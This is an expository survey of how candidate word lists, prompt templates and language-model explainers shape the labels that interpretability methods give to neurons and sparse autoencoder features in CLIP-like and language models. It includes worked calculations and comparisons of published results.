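A short list of expert terms can miss much of what a specialised network responds to. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features of a CLIP-like model for skin lesions, starting with only the eight diagnoses in a public collection of skin images as candidates. They then added labels written by GPT-5.2, because the model from the main experiment tended to give generic, non-medical ones. They had no image generator for skin lesions, so they report only the correlation measure. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 64 features received an added label.

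| Scoring method | Eight diagnoses (%) | With added labels (%) | With added labels, contrasting images shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.49 | 22.84 (55) | 22.88 (57) |
| SemanticLens | 18.34 | 15.98 (53) | 20.00 (55) |
| Linear Explanations | 13.97 | 12.89 (58) | 18.48 (62) |
| CSP, γ = 1 | 12.17 | 18.07 (57) | 21.56 (59) |
| CSP, γ = 0.5 | 16.65 | 21.55 (53) | 25.33 (57) |

At least 53 of the 64 labels changed in every case, far more than with the long base list. Two scoring methods nevertheless did worse with the labels written from top images alone. CLIP-Dissect gained less than 1.5 points, although nearly all its labels changed. With only 64 features, the standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

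The examples support the longer list better than these averages do. All the top images of one feature contain hair. No diagnosis describes hair, so the eight-name list could only label the feature as a response to some disease. With the added candidates, the label became "hair shafts present" or "dense scalp hairs". A list of only diagnoses would hide this feature from someone checking whether the model relies on irrelevant details.

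*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* describes a list that avoids this problem. It contains 369 terms for breast X-rays, ranging from anatomy to recommended follow-up, which were collected with the help of two radiologists from the standard reporting vocabulary, findings data and reports. It also contains 394 ordinary words for materials, natural things, objects and colours. Because a neuron can get a label unrelated to mammography, a medical label is more informative.

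A specialised list also contains many terms with similar meanings. In this one, 79 concepts concern calcifications, small deposits that can be a sign of cancer. The five best labels for one neuron all contained the word "calcification". If a small change in the scores swapped one of these terms for another, a radiologist might care, because some calcifications are harmless and others are suspicious.

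The main experiments in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* compare a network trained on mammograms with one trained on ordinary photographs, and find more mammography terms among the labels of the mammogram-trained network. All of these experiments use the same candidate list, so they do not show how the labels would differ with a list of common words.

### Common words against two million classes

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared CLIP-Dissect with a method that draws on about two million classes from Wikipedia. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, and labelled the 64 neurons in its dense layer in three ways:

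- CLIP-Dissect chose from the 20,000 common words.
- Concept Induction, their own method, used logical rules. For each neuron, it looked for a class, or a pair of classes, that fitted the strongly activating images but not the weakly activating ones.
- GPT-4 read the names of the objects in both groups of images and wrote a label for the difference.

Concept Induction uses only the objects that people have marked in an image, so a class can fit the image only if it covers one of those objects. This limits the advantage of having two million classes.

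To test a label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and counted how many of the pictures activated the neuron. They considered the label confirmed if at least 80% did. Here are six of the neurons, with that percentage after each label:

| Neuron | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk (89) | restaurants (32) | street scene (92) |
| 3 | night table (90) | dresser (95) | bedroom (98) |
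| 8 | shower stall, cistern (100) | restaurants (24) | bathroom (99) |
| 18 | slope (92) | dining (93) | outdoor scenery (92) |
| 43 | central reservation (96) | highways (100) | outdoor urban scene (91) |
| 48 | road (100) | bedroom (9) | urban street scene (99) |

Dalal and colleagues list labels from Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect for 48 neurons, and the two methods never gave a neuron the same label. Some pairs of labels are compatible, such as "night table" and "dresser", while others conflict, such as "road" and "bedroom". CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 agreed on two of the 48 neurons.

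These disagreements are weak evidence about the effect of word lists, because the methods differ along with the lists. For neuron 48, the list cannot explain the disagreement. CLIP-Dissect's candidates included "road", since it gave that label to another neuron, but it labeled this one "bedroom".

A further test suggests that CLIP-Dissect had suitable words but often matched them to the wrong neurons. The researchers trained linear classifiers to detect each label's concept from the activations of the whole layer. Average accuracy was 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 91.5% for Concept Induction's. The whole layer therefore contained information about "restaurants" and "bedroom", even where the neurons with those labels did not respond to them.

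Concept Induction produced 19 different confirmed labels, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. Dalal and colleagues count this in favour of their method and its large set of classes. However, counting different labels favours methods that use specific names. GPT-4 often reused broad labels such as "living room", but it had confirmed labels for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect.

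A confirmed label may still be a poor one. "Slope", "dining" and "outdoor scenery" were all confirmed for neuron 18, even though it also responded to about 70% of the pictures for other labels.

A direct test of the word list would label the same neurons with two different lists, keeping the network, probe images, CLIP model and scoring method fixed. It would record whether each neuron's label changed and whether the new label was more faithful. Comparing two lists of equal length would show the effect of coverage, and comparing a list with and without a block of extra words would show the effect of size. CLIP-Dissect can label several layers in minutes, so the test would take little time.

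## How does the word list shape the names of sparse autoencoder features?

SAE features of CLIP's image embeddings can get their names from a word list, without probe images. Each feature has a vector in the space where CLIP also embeds words, and the nearest word becomes the feature's name. Every feature therefore gets a name, even if no word in the list is close to it. In one SAE with 6,144 features, only 140 had a name that passed the researchers' checks.

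### Naming a feature by its nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the image embeddings of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The SAE rebuilds an embedding a from feature activations z₁, …, z_h, most of them zero:

a ≈ z₁p₁ + … + z_h p_h

The vector p_c is the dictionary vector of feature c. If c is the only active feature, the rebuilt embedding is a multiple of p_c. The dictionary vector therefore acts like the embedding of an image that shows the feature's concept and nothing else, and CLIP can compare it with words:

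name(c) = argmax over v in V of cos(p_c, T(v))

T(v) is the text embedding of the word v, and V is the word list, for which Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 common English words from CLIP-Dissect. (The paper prints "argmin" in this formula, which would select the least similar word, but its overview describes the highest similarity.)

The method works only when the SAE reconstructs vectors that CLIP can compare with text. An SAE trained on another image network has dictionary vectors that can't be compared directly with text, so naming its features again requires probe images.

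### Adding and removing words

Several features can share a nearest word. Rao and colleagues show two features named "tree" and two named "bridge" whose top images differ. They added more specific phrases to the list, and separately removed the original word:

| Feature | Original name | Name after adding phrases | Name after removing the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| first tree feature | tree | christmas tree | ornaments |
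| second tree feature | tree | tree in field | branches |
| first bridge feature | bridge | arch bridge | prague |
| second bridge feature | bridge | suspension bridge | lisbon |

Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge, so the last two names are not random. But they would mislead a reader into expecting the features to respond to the cities in general. Both city names were already on the list as the next-best matches, and they took over when "bridge" was removed. If a feature's correct name was never on the list, the feature would get a name like "prague" from the start, and a reader would have no sign that it was a substitute.

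Rao and colleagues suggest that users can control how specific the names are by editing the word list. They picked these four examples to illustrate the effect and do not count how many of the 8,192 features change names when the list changes.

### How well the names fit

In a small user study, Rao and colleagues showed people 12 top images for each of 15 features, together with the feature's name. Participants rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. The researchers chose five features from those closest to their names, five from the middle and five from those furthest away. They also included nine ordinary CLIP neurons, labelled with CLIP-Dissect using the same words.

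The 22 participants found the SAE features more consistent than the neurons, and the features' names generally more accurate. For both kinds of unit, consistency fell as the match between the unit and its label got weaker. A better word list might correct the names of some features that had a clear concept but a poor name, but it would not help those with no concept that participants could recognise. Five features at each level are too few to show how common each problem is. The study also compares two kinds of unit and two labelling methods at once, so the higher ratings for names may partly reflect clearer features.

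The researchers also used a dataset in which people had marked 102 attributes of scenes. They took the attributes as the word list, discarded features that were too far from any attribute, and merged features with the same name. The attributes predicted for each image had an average intersection over union of 18.3% with those people had marked. Comparing the image directly with each attribute's text embedding gave 22.0%, so using named features lost some information even when the list contained exactly the right words.

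### The gap between images and words

CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate cone-shaped regions of its space, a separation researchers call the modality gap, but nearest-word naming treats the two as interchangeable. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, measured the gap on a standard collection of captioned photographs. The average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two random images and between two random captions, but near zero between a random image and a random caption.

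The usual correction is to subtract the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescale all the vectors to length 1. After this step, Bhalla and colleagues found that the average similarity was zero among images, among words, and between images and words.

A short calculation shows when this can change a name. Let m be the average word vector and t the vector of a particular word, with length 1. Then

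cos(p, t) = (p · m + p · (t − m)) / ‖p‖

Subtracting m alone shifts every word's score by the same amount, p · m, so the nearest word stays the same. Rescaling t − m to length 1 can change the nearest word, because it favours words whose vectors were close to the average.

An offset in the image embeddings can also affect names. If a dictionary vector contains part of the average image embedding, words that suit any photograph are more likely to be chosen as its name. Bhalla and colleagues wrote the average image as a combination of words and got "closeup", "flickr" and "posed". These words identify something as a photograph but describe little of its content, which suggests that subtracting the average removes little useful information.

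The correction also affects how close a match appears. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that subtract a learned vector from each embedding before encoding it. When they subtracted this vector from the word embeddings too, a word's similarity to its closest feature was usually around 0.1, with the highest values between 0.15 and 0.2. Without the subtraction, correct matches scored above 0.42. More than 95% of the words had the same closest feature either way. They matched each word to a feature, so this result does not directly show how many features would keep the same closest word.

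Subtracting averages cannot solve the problem when a dictionary's features are divided between images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard SAEs trained on four models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, tend to learn separate features for images and text, even for the same concepts. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) shows how this can affect names. The researchers trained a classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings and used named features to explain it. An ordinary SAE identified the relevant concepts much less successfully than one trained to share features between images and text. The researchers attribute this difference to the naming step, which needs features that work for both images and text.

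### Names that pass validation

Even a random direction has a nearest word. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, as in the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any one word is typically about 0.03 above or below zero. With 20,000 evenly spread words, the nearest word would typically have a similarity of about 0.13. Real word vectors cluster, so the actual figure will differ, but a researcher can measure it by naming random directions with the same list. *VASAE* (2026), which names features by the nearest token (a word or part of one), reports the similarity with each name because the nearest token may not be close.

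Zaigrajew and colleagues go further and reject weak names. Their hierarchical SAE learns to rebuild each embedding several times, first from a few of its most active features and then from more and more of them. They name its features from a list of the most frequent single words in LAION-400M's captions. A name must meet three conditions:

1. The cosine similarity between the feature and the word is above 0.42.
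2. The best word is more than twice as similar to the feature as the second-best word.
3. Each feature keeps only one word, the most similar.

The table gives the number of features with valid names in three sizes of one version of this SAE.

| Features in the SAE | Pass conditions 1 and 3 | Pass all three | Share of all features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 237 | 140 | 2.3 |
| 12,288 | 257 | 132 | 1.1 |
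| 24,576 | 259 | 121 | 0.5 |

Quadrupling the number of features slightly reduced the number of valid names. One of the 140 valid names is "smile", with a similarity of 0.59. Nearly all the images and captions that most activate the feature with this name involve smiling, so the name fits.

The other 6,004 features may still be meaningful. Some may represent concepts that take several words to describe, and the list has only single words. Others may fail because the list has several words for the same thing, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". Suppose a feature has a similarity of 0.50 to "blue" and 0.45 to "bleu". It fails the second condition, since 0.50 is not twice 0.45. If the next word after "bleu" and "blau" scores 0.20, deleting those two words lets the feature pass with the same name. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that such near-duplicates prevent firm conclusions about how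 many concepts the SAE has learned.

The number of valid names depends on how the SAE was trained, as well as on the word list and the thresholds. With the same word list and 6,144 features, other types of SAE had between 8 and 238 valid names. The 0.42 threshold applies only to one way of treating the modality gap, since the same matches score about 0.2 when the learned vector is subtracted from the words.

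### Features that depend on other features

Sometimes the right name is on the list but the feature's dictionary vector does not point towards it. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an SAE whose features come in groups. The first group must rebuild an embedding on its own, and later groups add finer detail. A feature in a later group may record only how a specific thing differs from a more general one. The word nearest to the dictionary vector of a feature for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

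To name such a feature, Wittenmayer and colleagues first find its parents, the more general features that are nearly always active in the same parts of an image. They add the parents' dictionary vectors and the SAE's constant offset to the feature's own vector, then look for the word nearest to the sum. Including the vector for potatoes gives the feature a sensible name. Adding more words to the list would not have helped, because the original vector was not near any suitable phrase.

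They also found existing word lists too limited for specific features. Their list combines the 20,000 common words, words and phrases that people had rated as fairly concrete, and frequent words and two-word phrases from LAION-400M's captions. To compare their names with those from other methods, they took the ten strongest features for each image in a set of photographs and asked GPT-5-mini whether each named concept was present. GPT-5-mini judged their names present 42.8 percentage points more often than names chosen at random from the same method. This difference was 26.2 points for the hierarchical SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 points for Discover-then-Name. Each method had its own SAE and word list, so the comparison does not show how much the longer list contributed.

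### Choosing the words first

SpLiCE, a method from Bhalla and colleagues, starts from a fixed word list and describes each image as a weighted sum of a few words, so it needs no SAE and no naming step. The list contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, after some filtering. No two entries may have a cosine similarity above 0.9, which removes the closest synonyms.

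Let z be the image embedding after correction for the modality gap, and let C be a matrix with one corrected word vector per column. The method finds weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (the sum of the weights)

The first term measures how far the weighted words are from the image. The second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. In the experiments, λ was usually around 0.2 to 0.3, which left 5 to 20 words per image.

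When a word is missing from the list, a combination of others can replace it. For instance, images of ImageNet's "curly-coated retriever" are labeled "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed well. Nearest-word naming could give only one of the three.

But the weights are fitted together, so adding a word to the list can remove others from the description. Suppose the vectors for "yellow" and "fruit" are at right angles, the vector for "lemon" lies halfway between them, and an image has the same embedding as "lemon". With λ = 0.2 and only "yellow" and "fruit" on the list, each gets a weight of 0.51. Adding "lemon" gives it a weight of 0.80 and reduces the other two to zero. The two descriptions share no words, but both weighted sums point in the same direction as the image's embedding, so any test that depends only on that direction would give the same result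 for both lists.

Bhalla and colleagues compared similar lists in only one experiment. They collected a second list in the same way from the captions of MSCOCO, a much smaller set of photographs, and took the 5,000 and 10,000 most common words from each source. On CIFAR-100, the two 10,000-word lists gave almost the same zero-shot accuracy, and their weighted sums matched the original embeddings almost equally closely. The 5,000-word lists matched the embeddings just as well but gave lower accuracy.

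Accuracy and reconstruction are therefore stable between two lists of everyday caption words. The experiment does not measure whether the lists produce the same words for an image, and the lemon example shows that the words can differ. A researcher could check this by comparing the weights that shared words receive under each list for the same image.

Reconstruction is an especially weak test of the words. Bhalla and colleagues also replaced the word vectors with 15,000 random vectors, which often reconstructed the embeddings about as well as the real words did. But the real words gave much better zero-shot accuracy, so accuracy depends partly on what the list contains. Replacing the list with concepts written by a language model significantly worsened both accuracy and reconstruction on CIFAR-100, and adding the class names significantly raised accuracy on ImageNet.

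### Letting words activate the features

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the modality gap in a different way. They trained a new CLIP model with sparse embeddings instead of training an SAE on a finished one. Each of the 55,296 embedding dimensions serves as a feature, and negative values are set to zero. In the sparser of their two large models, fewer than 1% of the dimensions are active for a typical input. That model's average zero-shot accuracy on six datasets was 75.1%, the same as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison.

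Most of these features respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. The list combines 20,000 common English words with the first word of every synonym set in WordNet. They took only one word from each set to limit overlap in meaning.

They then compared each feature's top words with its top images from a sample of 80,000. For most features the two agreed well, although the paper gives examples rather than a rate. Some of the exceptions show how a name can be wrong even when the word strongly activates the feature:

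- One feature responded most to the word "conjunctivitis", an eye inflammation, but some of its top images showed eye makeup. Earlier in training it had responded to makeup products. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse makeup with inflamed eyes.
- Another responded to images of British money, buildings and food, while its top words were mostly names of cities. They call it the "British" feature, a better summary than any one city would be.
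- A third responded to both dog roses and rose hips, the fruit of the rose, so a name for only the flower would leave out some of the images.

The first case is the most serious for someone using the names to check a medical model, because "conjunctivitis" suggests a diagnosis that the feature does not reliably detect. A user can discover this problem by looking at the feature's top images, but not from a high activation for the word. Probe images are therefore still useful for checking these names, even though they aren't needed to produce them.

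## Do templates and averaging change neuron labels?

Putting candidate words into a template changes some neuron labels and tends to make them slightly more faithful. Nobody seems to have published how many labels change. The best available test implies that templates changed at least 4.5% to 6.4% of the labels from one method, depending on the image-text model. The true share could be much higher, because the test measured label quality, not whether labels changed.

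### What the text encoder receives

CLIP-Dissect gives CLIP bare words. SAND, a labelling method that masks images according to where a neuron responds, averages over 20 templates for ordinary photographs and uses a single template for chest X-rays. SemanticLens uses several lists (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*).

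| Method and task | Texts for each candidate |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | {} |
| SAND, photographs | 20 templates, such as "a blurry photo of a {}" and "There is a small {} in the scene" |
| SAND, chest X-rays | a chest x-ray containing {} |
| SemanticLens, searching for neurons | "{}", "a {}" and "an image of a close up of {}" |
| SemanticLens, sorting neurons into categories | the same three and "{}-like" |
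| SemanticLens, tracing how a network recognises an ox | "{}", "{}-like" and "an image of {}" |

The example code in SemanticLens' *A package for mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI model* uses another template, "a natural image showing {}". Two people labeling the same network with SemanticLens could therefore both follow published instructions but give the encoder different sentences.

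A template may not suit every candidate. SAND's list of more than 190,000 candidates includes verbs and adjectives, but "a photo of a" must be followed by a noun. Dreyer and colleagues put some context into the candidates instead. Their list has "mint color" among the colours and "mint" among the plants. A template adds the same words to every candidate, so it could not separate these two meanings.

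### The part of a template that all candidates share

The simple model from the section on classification adds up a shared template part, a word part and an interaction between the two:

t(i, c) = a(i) + b(c) + e(i, c)

The model is an illustration, but researchers can compute its parts from real embeddings. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove that simple averages give the best approximation without an interaction:

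- a(i) is the average embedding of all the words in template i.
- b(c) is the average embedding of word c over all the templates, minus the average of all the embeddings.
- e(i, c) is whatever remains.

Trager and colleagues found that such sums often approximate CLIP's embeddings well. One exception among their examples is "green house", which has a meaning that "green" and "house" do not convey separately.

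Let v be the average embedding of a neuron's top images. Nearest-word scoring gives word c the score

v · t(i, c) = v · a(i) + v · b(c) + v · e(i, c)

As in classification, the first term cannot affect which candidate wins. It also cancels in CLIP-Dissect. For each image, it multiplies every word's exponentiated similarity and the softmax denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

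This cancellation is exact only before the text vectors are scaled to length 1. Suppose two words have vectors of length 10.0 and 9.7 in the same template, and the shared part adds 2.00 to both scores. Dividing by the lengths changes these contributions to 0.200 and 0.206. For simplicity, the examples below use vectors of length 1 and count this difference as part of the interaction.

The shared part need not cancel in scores that correlate a neuron's activations with a word's similarities across images. Take a neuron that responds equally to a photo and a drawing of a dog, and not at all to a photo and a drawing of a cat. Suppose that a template containing "photo" adds 0.04 to the similarity of every word to each photo and nothing to the drawings. The similarities here are invented:

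| Text | Dog photo | Dog drawing | Cat photo | Cat drawing | Correlation with activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| pet | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| dog, in the template | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| pet, in the template | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

The label changes from "pet" to "dog", although the template added the same amounts to both words' similarities. Correlation divides by how much a word's similarities vary across the images, and the template reduced this variation for "dog" and increased it for "pet". Nearest-word scoring on the two dog pictures puts "dog" ahead by 0.01 with or without the template.

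### When the interaction decides between two words

The interaction can change the label under any of these scores. Suppose a neuron responds to sofas, and the candidates include both "couch" and "sofa". These numbers are also invented:

| Contribution to the score | couch | sofa |
|---|---|---|
| word | 0.262 | 0.258 |
| template "a photo of a {}" | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| interaction | −0.003 | +0.004 |
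| total | 0.279 | 0.282 |

"Couch" scores 0.004 higher than "sofa" on the word's own contribution, but the interaction is 0.007 higher for "sofa", so the label becomes "sofa". Swapping these two words is harmless, but the same margin could separate two candidates with different implications, such as two kinds of calcification on a mammogram.

More probe images would not fix this. They make v depend less on which images are in the collection, but e(i, c) depends only on the text. As v converges, the interaction's contribution also converges, usually to a nonzero value.

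Averaging over templates does help. Let s be the typical size of the difference between the two words' interactions. If the differences in T templates are independent, the typical size in their average is s / √T. If every pair of templates has a correlation of ρ, it is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / T)

Suppose s is 0.008 and the differences follow a normal distribution around zero. With one template, "sofa" overtakes "couch" about 31% of the time. Averaging over four independent templates reduces this to 16%, and averaging over 20 reduces it to about 1%. But if the templates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over 20 reduces it only to 25%, and adding more templates could not bring it below 24%.

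SAND's 20 templates are unlikely to be independent, since 15 contain the word "photo" and nine differ from others on the list mainly in mentioning a size. A shorter list of more varied sentences might work as well or better. Averaging also doesn't remove any advantage that a word has in every template. If "ATM" fits pictures better than "cash machine" in all of them, that difference is part of b(c).

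Trager and colleagues define two conditions that describe how much stability a labelling method needs. Under the stricter one, the words ranked for an image must stay in the same order in every template. Under the weaker one, only the top word has to stay the same. A method that reports one label per neuron needs only the weaker condition, but one that reports the five best labels needs something closer to the stricter condition.

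### Subtracting the empty template

SemanticLens tries to remove the influence of a template by subtracting the neuron's similarity to the template without a word in it. If t₀ is the embedding of this empty template, the score is

score(t) = cos(v, t) − cos(v, t₀)

*From What to How* (2025), which uses SemanticLens to label parts of CLIP itself, subtracts the similarity to an empty prompt in the same way. That similarity is the same for every candidate label, so subtracting it cannot change which label scores highest.

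The subtraction can still determine whether a neuron gets a label. Dreyer and colleagues discard labels that score below 0.025 in one analysis and below 0.01 in another. A neuron with a similarity of 0.27 to its best candidate and 0.25 to the empty template scores 0.02, so it would have a label only in the second analysis. The subtraction also matters when a user searches for neurons that match a given word, because the similarity to the empty template differs from neuron to neuron.

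The empty template only approximates the shared part. Trager and colleagues point out that the vectors in their decomposition are not the embeddings of the corresponding pieces of text. The average embedding of all the candidates in the template would give a more direct estimate of a(i).

The documentation of the SemanticLens software describes a different calculation for text searches. It subtracts the embedding of the empty template from the embedding of the filled one and then takes the cosine. With vectors of length 1, this gives

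cos(v, t − t₀) = (cos(v, t) − cos(v, t₀)) / ‖t − t₀‖

For a single query and template, this calculation ranks the neurons in the same order as the paper's formula, because the denominator is the same for every neuron. But if someone uses it to choose among labels, the denominator differs between labels and can change which one wins. Suppose two candidate labels have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 to a neuron, the empty template has a similarity of 0.20, and the denominators are 0.8 and 0.6. The scores are then 0.100 and 0.117, so the second candidate wins because it is closer to the empty template.

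### Two tests of label quality

*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested a template and the subtraction separately on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using about 80,000 WordNet nouns as candidate labels. The method keeps every candidate whose score is above a fixed share of the best score, so a neuron can have several labels. The F1 score in the table below is higher when the labels include the true name and lower when they also include wrong ones.

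| Text for each candidate | Similarity to true name (mpnet) | Similarity to true name (CLIP) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bare word | 0.612 | 0.850 | 0.327 |
| "a photo of" and the word | 0.608 | 0.855 | 0.336 |
| the same, minus similarity to "a photo of" | 0.695 | 0.886 | 0.420 |

The template alone made little difference to the three averages and lowered one of them. The subtraction helped much more. Ahn and colleagues suggest that it makes the concepts less uniform, which helps the method find more accurate ones. However, the subtraction does not change the order of the candidates, so it cannot have changed any neuron's best label. The gain must come from a change in which additional labels the method keeps.

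For example, suppose two candidates have similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, and the method keeps everything above 95% of the best score. The cutoff is 0.285, so it keeps both. Subtracting 0.20 from each leaves 0.10 and 0.09 and lowers the cutoff to 0.095, so only the first remains.

Dreyer and colleagues compared bare words with templates on 200 neurons in each of five networks trained on ImageNet, using three lists of candidate labels. They used an image generator to make 40 pictures for each candidate and measured how strongly each neuron responded to them. They then scaled each neuron's responses so that the candidate with the weakest response scored 0 and the one with the strongest scored 1.

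| Labelling method | Image-text model | Bare words | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.454 | 0.518 |
| SemanticLens | CLIP trained on LAION | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| SemanticLens | MobileCLIP | 0.497 | 0.542 |
| CLIP-Dissect | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP trained on LAION | 0.569 | 0.580 |
| CLIP-Dissect | MobileCLIP | 0.576 | 0.576 |

These results put a lower limit on the share of labels that changed. A neuron's score changes only if its label does, and a new label can raise the score by at most 1. The average score rose by 0.045 for SemanticLens with MobileCLIP, so at least 4.5% of the labels changed. With OpenAI's CLIP, the lower limit is 6.4%. For CLIP-Dissect it is about 1% or less, but more labels may have changed because improvements and losses can offset each other.

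CLIP-Dissect may gain less because it already penalises words that fit many neurons, such as a bare word whose embedding is close to those of photographs of every kind.

It is unclear whether SemanticLens gained from using a template or from averaging several. Dreyer and colleagues say this test used the template "a photograph of a {}". But their main benchmark used the mean of four texts, and its SemanticLens scores also average 0.542, which suggests that both results come from the same run. If the test did use the single template, it was almost identical to the image generator's prompt, "photograph of a {}", which could have favoured the labels chosen with that template.

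Dreyer and colleagues also say that subtracting the empty template made labels more faithful. Under the formula in their paper, this subtraction could not have changed any label in this test. The improvement must therefore come from the templates themselves or from subtracting vectors, as the software does.

### An experiment that would count the changes

SAND's test of a different setting is a good model for reporting label changes. SAND varies η, a parameter that controls the shape of the image masks, and compares the new labels with those from the default value of 0.10. The test used 50 neurons from an early layer of a ResNet-50 and 50 from a late one.

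| η | Same label, early layer (%) | Same label, late layer (%) | Average similarity to default label, early layer | Average similarity to default label, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 86 | 0.967 | 0.980 |
| 0.15 | 78 | 86 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| 0.20 | 78 | 88 | 0.969 | 0.979 |

About 80% of the neurons kept exactly the same label. The similarities look very high partly because they include all the unchanged labels, each with a similarity of 1. With η at 0.05, the labels that changed in the early layer have an average similarity of about 0.86. That number is hard to judge without the average similarity between two random candidates, which can also be high in some text encoders.

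A researcher could test templates in the same way. In the formula from Yan and colleagues, the neuron's function f would stay fixed, and only the text behind each concept c would change:

1. Choose several versions of the text: the bare word, two different single templates, and two averages of ten templates each, with no template in both.
2. Label the same hidden and output neurons with each version, keeping the network, probe images, candidate list and image-text model fixed. Do this with both nearest-word scoring and CLIP-Dissect.
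3. For each pair of versions, report the share of neurons with identical labels, separately for each layer.
4. For the labels that changed, measure their similarity in meaning with a separate text encoder, and compare their faithfulness on images that played no part in choosing them.
5. Label the neurons again with bare words and two random halves of the probe images, to see whether templates matter more than the choice of images.

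This experiment could test three predictions of the simple model. With nearest-word scoring, most label changes should occur where the two best candidates were nearly tied. Adding probe images should not make the labels from two templates converge. The two ten-template averages should agree more often than the two single templates, unless the interactions are strongly correlated.

The experiment would need little computation, since the image embeddings and activations can be reused. With 20,000 candidate words and 22 single templates, the text encoder would process 440,000 short sentences. Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect code saves text embeddings in a file named after the word list and the CLIP model, but not the template. Anyone using the code to test a new template should delete this file first. Otherwise, the program will load the old embeddings and the labels will stay the same.

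## Are labels written by a language model more reliable?

A language model can describe a neuron or feature in its own words, so its labels aren't limited to a fixed list. They depend instead on the instruction, the examples the model sees, and how the model tends to name things. The scores used to detect bad labels are also unstable. In one experiment, the same label for the same feature scored 0.73 with one set of texts and −0.01 with another.

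### Free-text labels for image networks

MILAN, the captioning model from the first section, gets its vocabulary and level of detail from the human descriptions it was trained on. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) point out in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* that using it in a new field requires collecting new descriptions, which can be expensive or impossible.

Describe-and-Dissect, the method from Bai and colleagues, avoids this, but the language model that proposes its candidate labels receives only captions of the top images. If the captions of ten striped objects mention the objects but not the stripes, the model is unlikely to propose "stripes". The generated pictures cannot correct this because they only help choose among the candidates.

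Hoang and colleagues left out the captions and showed the images directly to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the probe images that activate the neuron above a threshold.
2. Keep a fixed number of them that lie close together in CLIP's image space.
3. Shrink these images, arrange them in a grid, and ask GPT-4V what they have in common.

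Some answers were too vague to use, such as a description of the picture as various objects in different settings. Hoang and colleagues collected such answers in early trials and listed them in the instruction as bad examples, which made vague answers somewhat less common. The final labels therefore depend partly on which bad answers turned up in those trials.

GPT-4V also tended to refuse when the images shared no single concept. A refusal can be useful information, since a method that picks from a word list always returns a word, even when none fits. The second step makes refusals less likely by removing images that do not fit the rest. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things may then get a clear label for one of them, with no sign of the other. CLIP still influences the label, although it no longer scores words.

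### The explainer and the scorer

For features of language models, researchers use texts instead of probe images. The usual method, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced for single neurons in 2023, gives one language model the role of explainer and another (or the same one) the role of scorer:

1. Run a large collection of texts, called a corpus, through the network and find those that activate the feature most.
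2. Show some of these texts to the explainer and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the scorer this label and some texts, without the feature's activations, and ask it to predict how the feature responds.

Researchers then compare the scorer's answers with the real activations. Four scores are common:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guessing.
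- **Detection.** The scorer decides for each text whether the feature is active. The score is the AUC, the same measure that Tao and colleagues used for kidney scans, so guessing gives 0.5.
- **Fuzzing.** Some words in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The score is again an AUC.
- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label, as 0, 1 or 2, and the texts rated 1 drop out. The score is high if the texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't.

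Purity is average precision. Suppose the text with the highest activation fits the label, the next one does not, and the third one does. The share of texts so far that fit is 1/1 at the first fitting text and 2/3 at the second, so purity is the average of the two, 0.83.

### The instruction and the examples

Purity comes from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which combines it with three other measures. Clarity measures whether new texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature more than random texts do. Responsiveness measures whether existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than texts that don't. The fourth measure, called "faithfulness", tests whether increasing or decreasing the feature's activation makes the network write more about the concept. It measures the feature's effect on what the network writes, not how well the label predicts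 activation.

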